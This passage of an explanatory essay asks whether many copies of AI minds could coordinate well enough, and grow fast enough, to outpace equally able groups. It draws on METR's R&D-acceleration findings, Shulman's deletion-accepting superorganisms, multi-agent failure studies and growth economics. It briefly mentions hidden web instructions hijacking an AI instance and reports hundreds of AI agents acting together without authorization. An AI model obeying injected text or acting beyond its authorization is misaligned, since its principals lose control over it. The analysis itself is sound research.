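The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain, according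 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A doubling is remarkable for a whole company, but it is tiny compared with the number of agents. METR's figure could also be too high, because the scores come from tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't examine most of the strongest evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and did so.

Individual researchers report much larger gains. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times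 as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming each line of code is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

In most of this work, people use AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If a model can't make those contributions, another 30,000 copies of it can't either.

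## Whether copies can act as one

The LessWrong reply to the shared-limits argument claimed that AIs could coordinate better than people do. Even copies of one mind might coordinate imperfectly, though. A group can fail because its members want different things, know different things or divide the work badly, and copying helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Suppose an encyclopedia publisher makes a thousand copies of its best editor. The copies share the goal of making the encyclopedia accurate. They also start with the same information, but an hour later each has read different sources and knows things the others don't. Copying doesn't divide the work, so the publisher has to assign the articles, as with the 1,000 experiments in the earlier example.

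Identical minds in identical situations do the same thing, so something has to make the copies differ, even if it is only a number assigned to each. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes block each other by stepping to the same side, and exact copies would have more trouble avoiding this than most people do.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that shared goals alone could give copies a large advantage. He considers emulations of human brains, which Hanson calls ems. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

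Like Hanson, Shulman imagines temporary copies that do one short task and are then deleted. Each copy could start from the moment when the emulation worked best, so it would be rested and free of boredom. He thinks this might multiply output several times on tasks that take less than about an hour. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion, whereas an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

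The same willingness would allow experiments in education. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, delete all but the best, and start the next round from those.

It would also make loyalty easier to check. All copies start with the motives of the saved version, so the owner can test that version exhaustively before making more. Experience might change a copy's values, but copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before they had changed much.

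Shulman expects competition to favour such groups. If wages fall almost to the cost of hardware, even a modestly more productive group can outbid the others for computers. He also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would regard such losses as a disaster, but a superorganism might attack because it could replace its lost members as it built new hardware.

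As in Hanson's scenario, no member of the group needs to be cleverer than a human. If Shulman is right, a large capability gap could open between two groups even if their members are equally able.

It does require emulations that accept deletion, and he offers some evidence that such people exist. More than a third of philosophers in one survey thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. But as he notes, the question was about a person's own future self, whereas a copy facing deletion has to care about other copies of the same original. Some copies might accept deletion for other reasons, just as some soldiers are willing to die for their country.

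Replacing copies also takes time. If each copy runs for an hour and needs ten minutes to read its predecessor's notes, it spends a sixth of its time catching up. The owner could avoid this by saving a new version after a copy has learned something, but the new version would also keep any change in the copy's motives. The method therefore works best for short tasks that don't depend on much recent experience.

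### Merging instead of trading

AIs that aren't copies of one another may want different things. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make everyone in the larger company act in its interests. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

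In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he describes this as combining their utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Suppose one AI wants forests, another wants observatories, and they share a mountain. Covering it with forest is worth 10 to the first AI and 0 to the second, covering it with observatories is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and a mixture is worth 7 to each. A merged AI that gave both goals equal weight would score these options at 5, 5 and 7, so it would choose the mixture, with no partner to bargain with or cheat.

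The original AIs would still have to bargain over how much weight each goal gets. If forests counted for 90 percent, the merged AI would score the options at 9, 1 and 7 and cover the mountain with trees. Each AI would also need to check that the new one had the agreed goals and that the other had handed over its resources. Software is easier to inspect than a person's intentions, but nobody can yet read a large model's goals reliably from its parameters, and today's models contain no explicit utility function that an engineer could add to another. Merging may therefore be possible for future AIs, but it is weak evidence about how well current ones coordinate.

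### When two copies say "I"

Copies that begin with the same wishes can still conflict, because the word "I" refers to a different instance in each. If two copies think "I want to survive" and there is hardware for only one, they want incompatible things. A wish such as "I want the encyclopedia to be accurate" doesn't cause this problem, since the same result satisfies both.

Shulman distinguishes between caring about one's future selves and caring about "copy-siblings", which are copies of the same original. He argues that concern for future selves can produce concern for copy-siblings. If a mind A is about to split into copies B and C and cares about them equally, A will do best if B and C care about each other equally. A therefore has a reason to train itself to feel that way before the split.

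A current AI instance's goals depend on its instructions and what it has read, as well as its parameters. If an operator tells two instances of a model to each make their own programs run as fast as possible on a shared computer, they may slow each other down. An instance that reads a web page with hidden instructions may start working for someone else, even though it has the same parameters as the other instances.

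*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. Agents running OpenAI's o3 used about 27 market terms per 1,000 words of conversation, compared with fewer than one for Gemini-2.5-Pro. This suggests that some of the o3 agents treated their teammates as trading partners. Running the same model was evidently not enough to make them regard the group's work as their own.

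### Half a million channels

Copies with the same goal still need to tell each other what they have learned. Each of n copies can talk to n − 1 others, and each channel connects two copies, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible channels. Ten copies have 45, and 1,000 have 499,500.

Suppose every instance sends a 200-token update to all the others. In a group of ten, each instance reads 1,800 tokens. In a group of 1,000, each reads 199,800, which takes about 100 seconds at 2,000 tokens per second, and the whole group reads almost 200 million tokens per round. With a shared noticeboard, each instance would post its update once instead of sending it 999 times, but it would still have to read just as much.

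Large groups usually solve this with a hierarchy. The 1,000 workers could report to 100 team leaders, who report to ten managers, who report to one director. This adds 111 instances but needs only 1,110 channels, about 450 times fewer. Reading ten reports takes one second, and no instance has to read more than that.

However, a hierarchy loses information. Each leader and manager reads 2,000 tokens and passes on a 200-token summary. Together the workers write 200,000 tokens, but the director reads only 2,000. A message from one worker to another may also have to pass through five other instances.

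Even good summaries can leave out facts that are important only in combination. One worker may notice that a supplier measures in inches, while another, under a different manager, notices that the factory's drawings are in centimetres. Neither fact seems worth including in a summary. If every summary kept a random tenth of what it covered, the director would have a one in 100 chance of seeing a particular fact and a one in 10,000 chance of seeing both. The group could keep the full reports in a searchable archive, but somebody would have to suspect a problem before searching for it.

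### Planning for two robots

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) presents a mathematical result that shows why coordination is hard when agents have different information, even if they all want the same thing. In one example, two robots are pushing a box. Sending messages takes time they could spend pushing, so each robot often has to rely on its own sensors.

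Planning for a single robot is fairly simple. Suppose it chooses one of two actions at each step and then gets one of two sensor readings. There are four combinations per step, so over five steps it might have to choose in any of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 situations. A planner can start with the last step and work backwards, finding the best action for each situation separately. The work grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a computer can still handle ten steps, which give about 350,000 situations.

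With two robots, the planner can't treat the situations separately. The first robot's best action after a bad reading depends on what the second robot will be doing then, which depends on readings the first can't see. The obvious method is to compare complete plans. A five-step plan specifies an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible sequences of readings, so each robot has 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. That makes about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans, and trying them all would take 146 years at a billion per second. For ten steps, the number of pairs has 616 digits.

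Better methods can skip many of these pairs, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can solve every case in polynomial time. They showed that the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, a class that resembles NP except that checking the evidence for a "yes" may take exponential time. Unlike the usual claims that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Any exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the number of digits in the running time grows exponentially.

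In this result, both robots have the same goal, and a single planner writes both plans in advance. The difficulty comes entirely from what each robot sees while it acts, so copying can't remove it. But copies can each run the same planning program and arrive at the same pair of plans without communicating.

If the robots could share every reading instantly and without using any resources, they could plan as one. But sending messages uses resources, and a problem in which messages use too many to be worth sending is as hard as one without communication. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied, although sharing information can improve results. They also found useful classes that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including some in which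 one agent's actions don't affect another's situation.

Like NP-hardness, the result is about perfect plans in the worst case. Two people can carry a sofa downstairs without solving the general problem, and two robots can probably learn to do the same. The limit also applies to human teams, so it doesn't show that copies would coordinate worse than people.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

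Early teams of AI agents failed often. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks with seven popular systems. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent. Six experts studied about 150 of the records and identified 14 kinds of failure, and an AI model then classified the failures in the whole collection.

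About 32 percent of the failures fell into a category called inter-agent misalignment. In one case, an agent that handled a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username had to be in. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept trying to log in with a username in the wrong format. The largest item in this category, at 13.2 percent of all failures, was a mismatch between an agent's actions and its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without that item, the category accounts for about 19 percent. Many of the failures outside this category, such as repeating a step or not noticing that the task was finished, can also happen to a single agent.

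Changing how the agents were organised helped even when the model stayed the same. In a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended conversations without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4 percent increase in success. Adding a check against the task's original aim brought a 15.6 percent improvement. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't solve these problems, because even capable people fail in badly designed organisations. But the models they studied were mostly from the GPT-4 generation, and the records don't show how many of the failures would remain with 2026 models.

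Checking one another's work can also make a group perform worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. It also describes a case in which agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but people in committees make both mistakes too.

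Some problems arise only when agents are separated, for example because each has private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes the case of a team that never discovers one of its members has an ability it needs. Copies should have this problem less often, since each knows roughly what the others can do, but they may still not know which of them has access to a particular database.

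### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations to find out when teams are worth using. The study used nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave individuals and teams the same total budget for reasoning. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program combined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let workers message each other.

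| Team design | Financial research | Planning in Minecraft | Software repair | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +57% | −70% | −15% | 58% |
| Centralised | +81% | −50% | −3% | 285% |
| Decentralised | +75% | −42% | −5% | 263% |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | −2% | 515% |

The first three columns of figures show how much the team's success rate differed from a single agent's. The last column shows how many more turns of reasoning and response the team needed, averaged over all tasks.

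Financial research is easy to divide. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The average success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. The Minecraft tasks were much harder to divide. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

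Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent. They usually helped only when the single agent succeeded less than about 45 percent of the time. Coordination failures were more common in teams with more communication channels, at 12.4 percent in hybrid teams and 1.8 percent in centralised ones. Kim and colleagues predict that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent about seven.

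The largest teams in the experiment had nine agents, and two of the six task sets used only 20 problems each. The fixed computing budget is a more important limitation for comparing minds. Fixing the budget is the right way to test whether a team uses computing power better than an individual, but anyone who makes a thousand copies of a mind will normally give them more computing power too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a team could achieve with a larger budget.

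Later work suggests the same for questions that require connecting several facts. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), one agent matched or beat five kinds of team across three model families when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. Teams became competitive only when the single agent had trouble using the text it was given.

A formula in *PACE* (2026) helps to explain this. If K agents talk for T rounds with a total of B tokens, and instructions and repeated messages take up C tokens per agent, each agent has

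(B − K × C) / (K × T)

tokens left for reasoning in each round. Suppose the budget is 20,000 tokens. A single agent with 500 tokens of instructions has 19,500 left for one long line of thought. Five agents that talk for three rounds and use 1,000 tokens each on instructions and old messages have only 1,000 tokens per turn. That may be enough to read a filing but not to work through a difficult proof.

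### Larger teams

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose, while total token use rose throughout. Wu, Liang and Hu chose the optimum by token use rather than quality, so the result doesn't show that eight agents produced the best software.

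When groups doubled from 10 to 20 agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, most models completed more tasks in total. But a measure called pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for o3-mini. The agents had trouble handling so many requests and submitting finished work in time.

Some of this overhead is avoidable. *SquidAgent* (2026) identifies two sources that are easy to overlook: workers often repeat exploration that the coordinator has already done, and their results then have to be reconciled. The system it describes starts every worker from the coordinator's own state, gives them all a common set of conventions and runs work in parallel only when it estimates that this will be more efficient than doing it in order. It achieved twice the average throughput of the best competing team and the best overall quality. Because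 each worker starts from a copy of the coordinator's state, it has all the information the coordinator had when it divided the job, which no human manager can give a team.

Groups outside these experiments have been much larger. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had acted together without authorization the month before.

### Human teams and firms

Human groups have many of the same problems. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes time from those who already understand the project, and each newcomer adds communication channels. Copying an experienced member avoids nearly all the training but adds just as many channels.

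Brooks also described a team organised like a surgeon's, with a few specialists around one chief. Wu and colleagues built an agent team on this model, in which a coordinator assigns the work and limits messages between specialists. The team was competitive with other systems in quality and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer to finish.

The French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pull on a rope and found that eight people together pulled only about half as hard as the sum of their individual efforts. Later experimenters blindfolded volunteers and led them to believe that others were pulling behind them. The volunteers pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone, so part of the loss comes from people making less effort in a group. The rest probably comes from pulling at slightly different moments. Copies with a shared goal might keep up their effort,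 but they would still have to coordinate their timing.

Companies also spend a lot on auditors, contracts and bonuses because employees have interests of their own. A superorganism like the one Shulman describes could save most of that money. It would still need managers and plans, because these also help coordinate people who don't know what their colleagues are doing. The savings would depend on how much of a company's coordination cost comes from conflicting interests and how much from this lack of knowledge.

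A large group can be useful despite the work of coordinating it. Walmart employs about two million people, and almost none of the roughly two trillion possible pairs of employees communicate. Copies could organise themselves in the same way and do it faster. A good typist takes about ten minutes to type a 1,000-token memo, while the fastest service for Kimi K2.6 could write it in about a second. If a human team spends 30 percent of its time on meetings and memos, a team of digital minds that thinks and communicates a hundred times faster might also spend 30 percent. It would be no better coordinated, but it would finish work without outside delays in a hundredth of the time.

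## The Industrial Revolution and growth with unchanged brains

Human history is the best available evidence of what large groups of ordinary minds can do. The LessWrong reply to Egan relied on the Industrial Revolution, which transformed economic growth without changing brains, and on the technology gaps between societies. If equal minds have already produced such gaps, then step 5 of the shared-limits argument is false even among humans, and digital minds could produce another gap without being smarter than any living person.

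### Equal minds, unequal societies

On 2 September 1898, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought a Sudanese army about twice its size at Omdurman, near Khartoum. Kitchener lost about 50 men, while his artillery, machine guns and modern rifles killed more than 10,000 of the enemy. Most of his own soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, so a difference in brains can't explain the result.

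In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a much slower case. When the ice sheets melted, more than 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the rest of the world and from each other. By 1500 the most advanced technology was in Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Ranking the regions by size gives the same order. Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, and that everyone in contact with an inventor can use the inventor's ideas. Four regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could farm, but explaining the gap doesn't require a difference in intelligence.

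Defenders of the shared-limits argument can point out that such gaps close, because people who can understand the same things can learn from whoever is ahead. The United States used steamships to force Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and by 1905 Japan had built a modern navy and defeated Russia. This is a good argument about the long run, but catching up took Japan about fifty years, and an army can be defeated before then, as the Sudanese army was.

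### Two thousand years of doublings

The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong compiled in 2006. The last column converts each doubling time into a yearly growth rate.

| Year the doubling ended | Approximate length in years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.1% |
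| 1765 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

At its peak, growth was almost 70 times faster than in the first thousand years. It has slowed since, and the doubling after 1995 was taking more than 20 years.

The early figures are mostly guesswork. Output is estimated to have doubled between the years 0 and 1000, but if the figure for the year 0 is off by a factor of two, output either quadrupled or didn't grow at all. A researcher who has modelled this history concedes, in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal debate. The rise since 1800 is much better documented, and it is large enough for the LessWrong argument.

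### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides this history into three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. He found that each increased world output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 225,000 years during the hunting period. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he writes that world output now doubles about every 15 years, and that doubling took roughly 60 times longer in the farming period. The 15-year figure fits the fastest row of the table better than it fits recent decades.

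Hanson then asks what a fourth period would look like if it differed from industry as much as industry differed from farming. If growth sped up 60-fold from a 15-year doubling time, the economy would double every three months. But Hanson thinks the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of six years, which would be 150 times faster than farming. Another 150-fold increase would shorten the doubling time to about two weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that within a century or so the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

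He calls the evidence for this weak, and it is, because it consists of two transitions, one of them prehistoric. The *Hyperbolic growth* list also fits a different story, in which growth sped up more or less continuously until about 1975, with no separate periods to extrapolate from.

If Hanson is right, though, catching up would be much harder. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a country 20 years behind the leader produces about 40 percent as much. If the leader's economy doubled every month, a country one year behind would produce 1/4,096 as much. The Japanese of the 1850s had decades to learn, but under monthly doubling, a group of equally able minds that started a year late could be hopelessly outmatched.

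### Why growth took off

Economic historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, and digital minds would supply some of the proposed causes but not others.

Most obviously, they would supply a large number of people having ideas, which Kremer thought important. But China had more than twenty times as many people as Britain in 1750 and industrialised much later, so population size can't be the whole explanation.

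Joel Mokyr emphasises a culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. Copies of a model can share what they learn very quickly, although the companies that own them may keep it secret. Robert Allen argues that wages in Britain were high and coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers paid for themselves there but wouldn't have in France or India. Digital minds would reverse part of this by making thinking cheap, and employers would try to save on whatever was still expensive, such as electricity and skilled manual work.

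Other explanations depend on things that extra minds don't automatically provide. Douglass North stressed secure property rights and limits on the king's power. Kenneth Pomeranz stressed conveniently located coal and the cotton and sugar that Britain got from the Americas without using its own farmland. If growth depended on these, bad courts or a shortage of copper might still hold back a country full of digital minds.

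The claim that brains stayed the same is probably almost true of their biology, but by 1900 far more people could read, and better food had made many people healthier. A British engineer of 1900 could do things that a farmer of 1700 couldn't, mostly because of what he had learned. This supports the LessWrong reply more than it weakens it, because a developer can give every copy of a digital mind the best available education.

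### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe the growth of technology with the equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, for example how much a worker can produce in an hour, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. L is the number of researchers. δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much, partly because they duplicate each other's work.

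The exponent φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is above 0, existing technology makes research easier, as computers do for chemists. If φ is below 0, earlier discoveries make research harder on balance, because the easy ones have already been made.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(φ−1)

If φ is less than 1, a fixed number of researchers will produce slower and slower percentage growth, even if earlier ideas help them. For example, if φ is 0.5, then once technology is 16 times better, the same researchers improve it at a quarter of the original percentage rate, because 16^(−0.5) is 1/4.

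The result is different if higher output pays for more researchers. Suppose output rises in proportion to A and a fixed share of it pays for research, so L also rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), or A^0.25 in this example. When technology is 16 times better, its growth rate is twice what it was at the start. Each doubling takes about 16 percent less time than the last, so if the first takes ten years, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 63 years. Growth speeds up like this whenever λ + φ is greater than 1.

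Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point. A famous 1960 paper used this kind of growth to model world population, which is now about eight billion, and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026.

That prediction failed because people stopped using extra output to raise more children. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who had more ideas about farming. But families in rich countries now have fewer children than those in poor ones. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that an economy doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. With digital minds, a company could spend its revenue on chips and have more researchers as soon as the chips arrived. This is the strongest reason to think digital minds could restart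 the acceleration that ended around 1975.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each one. They found that the number of researchers has been rising and their productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8 percent a year.

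Medicine and farming show the same trend. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

Whether this means that ideas are harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chip density doubled about 25 times, making chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. Each researcher today adds well over a million times as much density as one did in 1970.

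The chip figures also show that growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. If each doubling of density had let the industry run twice as many digital researchers on its chips, it would have had far more researchers than it needed to keep up that pace. This calculation is rough because it ignores the rising cost of chip factories, which digital researchers can't replace.

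Researchers have tried to estimate the same ratio for AI software. They call it r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Since r equals λ/(1 − φ), it is above 1 when λ + φ is above 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the number of digital researchers eventually makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, the chips can run only 1.7 times as many, and each round brings a smaller gain than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but warns that the data are limited and the models simple.

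### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a careful case against runaway growth. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has provided it.

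He compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. He argues that using AI researchers doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the pond and not from the people fishing. Even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

This is correct, but the number of researchers also matters. If each discovery makes it possible to support more researchers, total discoveries can keep rising even as each researcher makes fewer. A value of λ + φ above 1 represents this case, and φ can still be well below 1. The argument therefore needs research productivity to fall fast enough, and Thorstad does not estimate how fast that is.

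His next objection is that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. New mines, factories and power stations, for example, take time to build. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence could grow a thousandfold in 18 months, but weaker reasons to doubt a large capability gap, because a group that did everything ten times faster than its rivals would already be far more capable.

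Thorstad also cites the end of Moore's law. Transistors have shrunk to about ten times the diameter of an atom, they overheat if engineers pack them too closely, and new factories cost billions. But AI companies have kept increasing their computing power by buying more chips. By one estimate, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 each year.

His last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein shapes. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He is right, but as the chess ratings showed, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. The economic argument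 doesn't depend on an intelligence scale, because it is based on measures of what people or machines produce.

Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the positive case for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. His evidence is that the fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

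Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid progress are no stronger. One is that an AI could improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent.

None of this directly supports the shared-limits argument, and the Industrial Revolution did not make anyone a thousand times more intelligent. Thorstad says he is not attacking weaker economic claims about AI and growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. He also accepts that diminishing productivity may not be a severe problem for research only slightly beyond current knowledge.

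### Unlimited researchers with limited computing

AI research needs not only thinking but also experiments, which use a lot of computing power. If an AI company suddenly had millions of digital researchers but no extra chips for experiments, most of their ideas might go untested.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort:

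F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power for research, L is labour from humans or digital minds, and γ is the weight on computing. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like gas and electric heating. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and when one is short, adding more of the other is nearly useless.

Suppose both weights are one half and σ is 0.5. The formula simplifies to

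F = 2KL/(K + L)

When K and L both equal 1, research effort F is also 1. If K stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises F to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited labour would raise it only to 2.

| Labour, with computing fixed at 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

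Showing that thinking and computing are complements (σ below 1) establishes that the ceiling exists, but not that it is low. With equal weights, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by 16 when σ is 0.8 and by 512 when σ is 0.9.

With the values used earlier, λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, even a permanent doubling of research effort would eventually make technology about 2.8 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

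Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have bought a lot more computing per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

But as the best models grow, realistic experiments need more computing too. If training a leading model takes 100 times as much computing as before, so does a full-scale test of a new training method. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-full-scale experiments a company could run, instead of how much computing it had, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

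If σ is above 1, better software alone could produce explosive growth as long as λ + φ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, it could do so only if φ alone were greater than 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already have produced explosive growth, and the evidence from Bloom and colleagues suggests that this did not happen.

Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the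 largest models.

People can also be a bottleneck if only they can do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a share of human-only tasks that shrinks as AI improves. If a 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share by 0.5 percent, technology has to become four times better to halve the share. Whether growth takes off depends partly on how fast the share shrinks, so a bottleneck that is decisive today may not last. The model deliberately leaves out computing for experiments, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

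All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, which is reasonable over a few months. Over several years, a company whose AI earns money can buy more chips.

### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. For this to happen, better AI must speed up research enough that the next improvement comes faster than the last. They test for this by multiplying three numbers, and the condition is met if the product is greater than 1.

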